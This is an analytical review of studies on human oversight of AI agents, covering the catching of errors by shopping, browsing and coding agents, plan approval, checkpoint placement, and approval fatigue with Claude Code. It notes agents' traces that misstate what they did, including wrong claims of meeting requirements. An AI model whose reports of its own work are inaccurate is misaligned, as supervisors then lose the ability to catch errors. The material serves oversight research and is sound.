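|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
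| Disguised information | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |

Across the 16 designs, the rates average 72% for browsing and 85% for supervising. Tang and colleagues say that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes four ties. The rate rose in ten tasks and fell in two. Each rate comes from only about eleven people, so one person's choice can move it by about nine percentage points.

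Much of the credit may belong to Operator. On the eleven designs it had avoided by itself, a supervisor only had to let the recording play, and supervisors' rates average 98%. On the five where it had stopped to ask, the outcome depended more on the person, and the average was 54%. That is still better than the 33% that people managed on those five when browsing, although supervisors let the manipulation through almost half the time. (This assumes that the recordings resembled Operator's earlier runs.)

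Supervisors also avoided manipulative designs by being cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and the study counted this as avoiding the design even if they had not identified it. They may have been more willing to object without being any better at telling a manipulative page from an honest one. The study included no honest sites, so it could not measure false alarms.

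People's own reports suggest that they noticed less while supervising. They said they had been unaware of a manipulative design after 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they browsed themselves. The difference is small, but it runs opposite to the avoidance rates, which were higher under supervision and would, on their own, suggest that supervising made people more alert.

The interface may partly explain this. One panel showed the agent's plan as text, like a chat, and the other showed the web page. Most participants switched between the two. Eight described having to do this, and it often made them miss actions on the page. Some followed only the text. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the text described its actions but not its reasons. Trying to understand the agent took effort that they could have spent examining the website.

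When participants looked at the page, they tended to look where the agent was working. Four said they paid attention only to the product it selected, and two inspected only the tab it opened. One said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Someone shopping without an agent has to look at several products to choose one, and may notice a better offer or a suspicious claim while doing so.

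Browsing by hand also had weaknesses. People skimmed for anything that stood out, and many registered for an account because they were used to websites requiring one. They were better at catching results that contradicted their intentions, and 70% removed the extra item from the basket. This fits the earlier evidence that people notice visible departures from their expectations more easily than plausible defaults.

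The supervisors in this study had nothing else to do. Outside the lab, a person who delegates her shopping probably wants to do something else meanwhile, and the reliability experiments suggest that she would miss more errors if she did. On the other hand, she would know her own tastes and budget, while these participants were shopping for products that someone else had chosen.

### Approving a plan

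A supervisor who doesn't want to watch every click can ask the agent for a plan and correct it before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. It used software tools directly instead of clicking through websites, but its supervisors faced much the same decision as those of a browsing agent.

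Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plans by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the other half had to accept them. Within each half, some people then reviewed every action as the agent proposed it, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. The others let the agent carry out the whole plan. This is how often each group ended up with a correct result:

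| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Reviewed actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
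| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people made little difference to accuracy overall. It helped in some tasks, but people also made sound plans worse. When they could edit the alarm plan and then let the agent carry it out, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. On average, these people distrusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 13% of the time. If distrust counts as calling the plan wrong, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate and d′ is about zero. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate.

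Some of that trust was reasonable. A plan counted as flawed if, for example, it had a wrong detail, but the flawed credit card plan still led to a correct payment 78% of the time without any help. People were asked about the outcome, so those who trusted this plan were usually right, even though He and colleagues scored them as wrong.

The currency plan is a better test because it always failed when people couldn't edit it. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both exchanges in a single main step, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent made one exchange and skipped the other. Only 11% and 20% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan distrusted it.

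The plan listed both requested exchanges in a sensible order, so comparing it with the request would not have revealed the fault. To see it, a user also had to remember how the software converted steps into actions. The tutorial had explained that rule, and splitting the step would have fixed the problem, but few of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both exchanges. Those who reviewed the actions might have noticed that one exchange was missing, but by then they could not add a step. The Boeing 757 pilots had a similar difficulty when they consented to their automation's proposals, because they too had to predict how it would carry out a sound instruction.

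A plausible plan can also mislead because the agent may not follow it. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when the agent had to choose from several suggested itineraries, it often picked one that didn't match the request. Checking the plan couldn't have revealed this error. Reviewing the agent's actions gave people a chance to catch it, but raised the share of correct results only from 6% to 23%.

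People who took part in planning or execution felt less confident about that stage than people who left everything to the agent, and they reported a heavier workload. Across all groups, people were only slightly less confident in worse plans, so their confidence gave them little help in telling which plans needed fixing. One participant mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

Newer models probably write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. Flawed plans would then be rarer but not necessarily easier to recognise, because a model that writes better can also make a bad plan more convincing.

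### What people try to fix in advance

Many people try to prevent errors by writing longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 software engineers, researchers and designers, all experienced AI users, each described a project lasting several months in two documents, one for a new colleague and one for an AI system. They had 20 minutes for each.

They wrote an average of 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. The colleague got a goal, some reasons to care about it, and room to work out the rest, which Petridis and colleagues compare to a compass. The AI got something more like railway tracks. Participants added three kinds of detail for it:

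- All of them prescribed outputs. One person who wanted a tool for scriptwriters included a sample dialogue and asked for character summaries and a five-act structure.
- Half specified sources. For a home renovation, one participant listed the city's building and planning departments and even posts on social media.
- Many set rules for checking in. One told the AI to get her approval for its search criteria before it began a literature review.

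These details are mostly meant to prevent errors of specification and interpretation. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. He could prevent that by naming the database, but only because he had thought of the problem. An invoice owner who never considers the difference between invoice and payment dates will leave it out even if the prompt is long.

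Participants knew about this limit. Some said people often start without a clear idea of what they want. One compared delegation to steering a rover on Mars, where a wrong command takes many minutes to arrive and cannot be taken back. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should first produce a rough draft, or do a small version of the whole job, because people find it easier to recognise a problem than foresee it. A test run of a literature review with only a few papers might show, for example, that the agent can't open the main library.

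This seems like a good idea and would have exposed the missing currency exchange, but the study did not test it. No one ran the specifications either, so there is no evidence that the longer ones would have prevented more errors. They could also help the supervisor detect errors by providing a written list to check the result against, though a longer list takes more time to check.

### When an agent should stop and ask

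An agent that stops for review after every step wastes its supervisor's time, but if it stops only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put checkpoints so that a person spends as little time as possible getting a correct result.

In an initial observational study, eight people used three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the work only at the end. Participants usually looked at the final result, searched the trace from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The most common problem was a trace that didn't match what the agent had done. In one case, the list of actions showed a click on 4 July but the screenshot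 showed 9 July, so a supervisor who read only the list would have missed the error.

The model turns this routine into a calculation with five quantities:

- pₖ is the chance that the agent gets step k right.
- c is the time a person needs to confirm the state of the work at a checkpoint.
- d is the time she needs to inspect one step while looking for a mistake.
- f is the time she needs to explain the correction.
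- r is the time the agent needs to redo one step.

The times can differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if they are constant. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time still to spend is

T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all of those steps are right, and F(m) is the chance that m is the first wrong one. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if all later checkpoints are in the best places, and it is zero once the person has verified the final step.

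The user always spends time c on the check. If she finds no errors, she continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, she inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction. The agent then redoes everything from m to j, and the process resumes from the last correct step. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule.

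Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with a task of five steps, which the agent gets right with chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each cost one unit of time. The time for explaining corrections doesn't affect where the checkpoints should go, so it can be left out here. With a first checkpoint after step 2, the expected time is

T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (1 + 2 + 7.51) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48) ≈ 7.51

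Both steps are right in 49% of cases, which leaves 3.22 units of expected work. Step 1 is wrong in 30% of cases. The person then inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and they are back at the start with 7.51 units to go. In the remaining 21%, only step 2 is wrong, so the person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and they resume after step 1 with 5.48 units to go.

This is the best place for the first checkpoint. If the first two steps are right, the next checkpoint should come at the end. The same formula gives about 9.0 units for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early checkpoint helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and a mistake there would force the agent to redo the most work.

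In the user test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping basket, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error in six of each person's seven trials. Average time was 265 seconds with the single check and 229 with the model's checkpoints, about 14% less, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

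The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

These results concern time, and Zhou and colleagues did not report how often people missed an error. They assumed in their model that people never do. If a supervisor approves a faulty step, the model marks that step and everything before it as correct, so any later search starts after the mistake. In the observations with real agents, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In some of these, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find the step that caused it.

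The model also measures losses only in time, but an agent that pays the wrong person causes harm that can't be measured by the time needed to redo the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checkpoints for such actions, however reliable the agent is, and adding money and risk to the model. A fuller model would also need to allow for people becoming less attentive as the number of checkpoints grows.

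### What approval rates can show

The most extensive figures on how people use checkpoints come from the coding agent Claude Code. It doesn't mainly browse websites, but its supervisor has the same choice to approve or refuse an action. By default, it used to ask before every file change and terminal command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to a mode in which most approvals come from a classifier, a program that judges whether an action is dangerous.

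Users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* takes an earlier figure of 93% as evidence that human review is not working as a safeguard.

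An approval rate alone can't show whether people notice dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are dangerous. A supervisor who refuses only those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones. Anthropic says most of the actual requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so even very attentive people would have approved nearly all of them.

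A better test is to give people commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this too, and Hyrax reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate is. However, Anthropic published these figures to justify removing the approval requests. A full comparison would also need the rates at which the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands.

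Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involved 16 decisions, and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject about 39% of plans even if they read them no more carefully than individual requests. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds. The currency experiment shows that people can be willing to edit a plan without finding what is wrong with it.

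Interruptions are another possible sign of attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code work without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

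Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned when to step in, just as people who had steered by hand became better at watching an autopilot. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. People also interrupt to add information or to change the task. Those who kept having trouble with the agent may have given up long before their 750th session.

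The rise in automatic approval is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users start with manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had. To find out whether users notice fewer errors after switching, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong.

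## Reviewing a browsing agent's finished work

Many people delegate a task so they can do something else and come back to a finished result. By then they can no longer steer the agent, but they can take their time reviewing its work. They have the agent's answer and its trace, and they can repeat parts of the task themselves if they doubt the answer.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, led from Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace lists the plan, every action and the reason for it, with summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots.

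### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt or review them as they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer.

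The most common problem was the price of a child's ticket, which the agent couldn't find and estimated in six attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The agent had added the estimate into a total, so participants couldn't tell from the total alone that it included an estimated price.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to get them. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one wanted the highest price and one wanted the weekend price.

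These last two problems are specification errors, because the request left out where the family lived and when it would visit. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted them as errors only if the participant had specified something different, so 10 out of 12 is a generous score for the agent.

Someone buying the tickets by hand would have been more likely to notice the question about residence, because the aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, and she would have known whether it applied to her. The agent consistently left it unticked. On the website of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the visitor was a resident. In both cases it seems to have taken the easiest path, as a person can too.

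The other tasks went better. Participants had the agent add a pizza to a shopping basket, and only one of nine attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the basket when there were two. One participant's search for tuna appetizers found only five of six recipes, but this was not a missed error, because the participant noticed and decided that five was "probably good enough".

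Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd, and some had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants were using an unfamiliar system and handling three tasks at once, which probably made them miss more errors.

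### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a trace:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave the answer with a short written justification, in which underlined phrases referred to the evidence.
- The specification display listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a search for trains being limited to Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as leaving guests out of the price of a museum membership.

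Participants could click on parts of any of these displays to see the relevant screenshots, and could always open the full trace. They saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. The percentages below come from the study, and the counts are a reconstruction that fits them.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
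| Correct answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the specification display may have done best only because its two errors were easier to find. The differences between displays on wrong answers are also only three judgements each. Participants could reply that there was too little information to decide, and this counted as correct for some tasks, so not every success meant that someone had found the error.

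Participants took about a third longer with the specification display. They also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Several found the lists hard to follow because they had lost track of what the agent had done and in what order. This may explain some of the accuracy, since people have more reason to check the details when a summary doesn't give a complete account.

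On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for general preference. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how much they thought each would help with checking put it first, because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. This was the most noticeable pattern of overreliance in the study. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

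A good process can still produce a wrong answer, because many errors occur within a single step. An agent that opens the right website, finds the right page and reads the wrong line will still have a sensible flowchart. A flowchart mostly helps people find errors in the choice or order of steps. One participant, for example, noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child. Similarly, in the earlier experiment on approving plans, a sound plan for a trip to Japan often ended in the wrong itinerary.

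Some invented numbers show how little a reasonable process may reveal. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the supervisor should raise her estimate that the answer is correct only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

If the process looks strange, however, the chance that the answer is wrong rises to 80%. A strange process is therefore a good reason to check further, though reviewers still have little reason to stop checking when the process looks normal. One participant used the trace this way, double-checking when the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken.

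A trace also leads the supervisor along the agent's path, because it shows the sources the agent used but not the better ones it never opened. One participant complained that citations force people to think the same way as the agent, so that they can check its path but not compare it with alternatives. Similarly, the supervisors of the shopping agent looked only at the products it selected.

### A fairer test

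The third study had 12 new participants and balanced the tasks between two interfaces. One showed the standard trace, and the other added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence, linked to one another. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface, and had about five minutes per answer.

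In the table, the effect size is the difference between the interfaces, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Standard trace | With added lists | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
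| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Every interval except the last includes zero, so the lists may have made no difference to accuracy or speed. The clearest effect was that participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface.

The accuracy figures combine correct and wrong answers, but the two can be separated. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, 24 on correct answers and 24 on wrong ones. With the new interface, accuracy was 77.1%, or 37 out of 48. The results contain no case of someone rejecting a correct answer with that interface, so participants must have accepted all 24 correct answers and caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

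With the standard trace, participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9%). Their confidence ratings for false alarms had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. If there were two false alarms, participants accepted 22 correct answers and again caught 13 wrong ones.

The reported times allow a check. Weighting the average time for each kind of judgement by these counts gives

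- standard trace: (13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 22 × 208.39 + 2 × 151.31) / 48 = 232.87 seconds
- with added lists: (13 × 229.63 + 11 × 234.48 + 24 × 210.71) / 48 = 221.28 seconds

Both results match the reported averages to the second decimal place. If there had been one false alarm for the standard trace, the first result would have been 233.67; with three, it would have been 232.08.

People caught 54% of the errors with either interface. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on agents' summaries of their own work, describes the new interface as improving confidence more than accuracy, but accuracy on wrong answers did not improve at all.

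The comparison may understate how much the lists can help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the results may have evened out because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves. People who delegate a task to save effort would rarely redo it, and several participants said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life.

### Why missed errors felt more certain

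The green ticks are a likely reason for the higher confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the list showed a tick beside that requirement. A supervisor who read the claim and then saw the tick might count them as two pieces of evidence, though the tick only repeated the claim.

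Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. They could do this carefully and still miss an error elsewhere. Better-organised evidence lets people complete more of these checks, and each one may make them more confident in the whole answer. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test a version without ticks, so they can't say how much the ticks contributed.

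The new interface may also have made confidence less useful as a warning. With the standard trace, people who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 if it was correct and 3.64 if it was wrong. They seem to have sensed when an answer might be wrong, and could have rechecked the ones they felt unsure about. With the lists, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. This is tentative because people missed only 11 errors with each interface.

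This study was a limited test of assumptions because its tasks came from a benchmark that gave each a single correct answer, and participants had to imagine that they had asked the questions. Several participants said assumptions would be more useful in daily life. A family from Seattle that read "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would see the mistake at once, even though nothing in its request contradicted the answer.

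A list of assumptions helps only if it includes the one that matters. People wrote the lists in this study, but a working product would have to generate them automatically. An agent that overlooks the difference between invoice and payment dates probably won't include it in the list. Two participants became suspicious when a list was very short, which seems sensible.

### Returning to the evidence

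Another approach is to cut the trace down to the pages that support the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 browsing-agent runs and marked the steps a person would need in order to check the result. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, and only 3.1 of them, about 25%, were evidence. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The HANSEL system picks out the evidence pages and reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. An ordinary link often leads to a page without those settings, so the user has to recreate the search. With HANSEL, the user in effect checks the agent's work by direct manipulation. If an agent looking for the cheapest flat in Detroit has searched the wrong place, for example, the user can see the location on the page, correct it there and get new results.

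In a test with 14 participants, HANSEL reduced the time and effort of checking. But Zhang and colleagues measured these gains on tasks that participants completed correctly, so the result does not show that people missed fewer errors. The system also found only 86% of the pages that people had marked as evidence, and a reviewer who reads only the short list could miss an error on one of the other pages. A selection of visited pages also cannot include a cheaper flat on a page the agent never opened.

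A diagram of the process can still be useful, even though the flowchart did poorly. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a completed run into a graph of its steps and the data passed between them. Users can edit the graph and run it again. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained errors in the prompt or in the agent's work. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph than in a prompt-only condition.

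The two findings are compatible because the flowchart did worse than other summaries of the same kind of trace, while Wu and colleagues compared their graph with having no graph. They also found that people succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against one another. A graph could help people if they use it to find the underlying files and results, but could mislead them if they accept it as a complete account.

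### Giving the reviewer a routine

Designers can change how the reviewer uses the display instead of changing the display itself. The US Army developed the after-action review, in which people go through what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts it for people reviewing an AI system.

The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. They watched an AI player lose a game and looked for problems in its reasoning. At two points the game paused, and a diagram showed some of the moves the AI had considered and what it predicted would follow. The diagrams contained ten known errors. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round.

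Everyone saw the same diagrams and predicted the AI's next move before seeing it. The 33 people in the review group then wrote down what the AI had done, why they thought it had done it, and what they would change. They answered the same questions about each problem they found, could give it a label, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other 32 wrote down only what the AI had done and then searched the diagram in any order.

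| | With the review routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten errors (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Score for how many reports were real errors (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The routine helped people find about three times as many errors. Precision also rose, although it would normally have fallen if people had only become more willing to call things wrong. Together, these results are better evidence of improved detection than a higher hit rate alone.

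Khanna and colleagues also say that people using the routine were almost six times as likely to find a given error. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of finding an error (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). If 40% of one group and 10% of another find an error, the odds ratio is six, but the first group is only four times as likely to find it.

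The routine also took significantly longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. It combined several changes, so the study can't show whether the questions, the fixed order or the labels mattered most. Participants also knew that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems, whereas someone checking an aquarium price may have no reason to suspect an error. Even with all this help, they missed more than three-quarters of the errors, although the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to see.

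Still, asking "what would I change?" might make the reviewer less likely to accept a result just because the process seems reasonable, since the question makes them think of alternatives. Nobody would answer three questions about each of 240 invoices, but the owner could do it for a handful, such as the faint scans or those dated in December.

### Pointing at likely errors

A tool can also show people where to look for errors. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment on this. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave Accenture's research staff text from ChatGPT and asked them to write two short company profiles. The experiment had 140 participants, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a Fortune commentary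 by Accenture's chief responsible AI officer.

One group saw plain text. A second saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things the prompt asked for but the text left out. A third also saw purple highlighting on passages that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably correct.

People with plain text missed 31% more errors than those with error highlighting in the first profile and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative to the number of errors missed with highlighting, so they don't show what share of the errors either group caught.

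The blue list made a larger difference. People detected 17% of the omissions without it, 54% with the orange and blue marks, and 48% with all three colours. Surprisingly, they still missed about half of the omissions when the list named them, though some people may have decided that the missing material didn't belong in the profile. The blue list is made by comparing the text with the prompt, so, like a list of requirements, it can't reveal anything the prompt never mentioned.

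Marking the probably correct passages seems not to have been worth the extra time. People with all three colours took 43% longer than the plain-text group on the first profile and 61% longer on the second, but detected no more omissions than people with two colours. With two colours, the increase in time was not statistically significant. The green ticks in Magentic-UI's new interface also drew attention to what was supposedly right.

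All three groups agreed about equally with the statement that they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's article *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. But agreeing with the statement doesn't show how many errors people thought they had caught, so the answers only suggest that people helped by the highlighting didn't feel more aware of errors than the others.

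Algorithms and people together produced the highlights in this experiment, and a real tool would make more mistakes. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report how many of those each group caught. That number is important for any tool of this kind, because readers may assume unmarked text is correct and check it less carefully than they would without the tool.

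## Programmers checking code written by an agent

Code is easier to check because programmers can run it. A programmer who doubts a function can give it an input for which she knows the right answer and see whether the function returns it. But this exposes an error only if she chooses an input that triggers it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers notice errors in code written by an agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they mainly checked whether the result worked. One paid little attention to what a coding agent was doing "unless it is not working". The experiment therefore compared errors that visibly stop the code from working with errors that don't.

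### Silent and visible defects

The 36 participants all knew some Python, and each completed six short tasks. For each task, they read a brief that listed all the requirements, then asked an agent to write one function. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. Before they could hand in the work, it had to pass a set of hidden tests, called pre-merge checks. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

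Each participant met three conditions twice:

- In the correct condition, the agent's code met all the requirements and passed the checks.
- In the silent-defect condition, the code broke one requirement but still passed.
- In the visible-failure condition, the code was badly wrong. It might return nothing at all, for example. The checks failed, and a comment explained the problem.

Nobody could hand in work that failed the checks, so the visible failures were almost impossible to overlook. Only the silent defects meaningfully tested whether people notice errors. These were all execution errors, because the brief specified what the code should do, so the experiment provides no evidence about requirements that people forget to state.

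The billing task shows why a silent defect can survive a good deal of checking. The function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them too. Here are three possible tests, with invented amounts:

| Charges in the test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
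| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the error. Rerunning the example supplied with the task doesn't help if the faulty code already gets it right. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought because it checks one of the requirements, but not the one the code gets wrong. Even a live display of the values inside the code wouldn't reveal the error unless the input included a refund. The participant could also find the error by reading how the code handled refunds.

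### Where the checking failed

One participant did not attempt a final silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Dissanayake and colleagues used the recorded actions and messages to work out how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | What happened to those that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 made only general checks, and 2 fixed the defect by another route |
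| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 didn't recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 failed to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%, including two fixed by another route. In four more attempts they noticed the defect but failed to repair it, so they noticed about 45% in total.

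Very few people did no extra checking. In most of the 43 failures, they checked something that could not have revealed the defect, often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Once they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 attempts, so choosing what to test seems to have been harder than interpreting the result. The people in the other five attempts resemble the 747 pilots who looked at the mode indicator but didn't work out what the change meant.

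Some participants left the choice of test to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that code often gets wrong). Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may also write a test that expects the wrong total. A participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement to ignore capital letters, tested it themselves, and found that the code failed.

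### Differences between rounds, tasks and people

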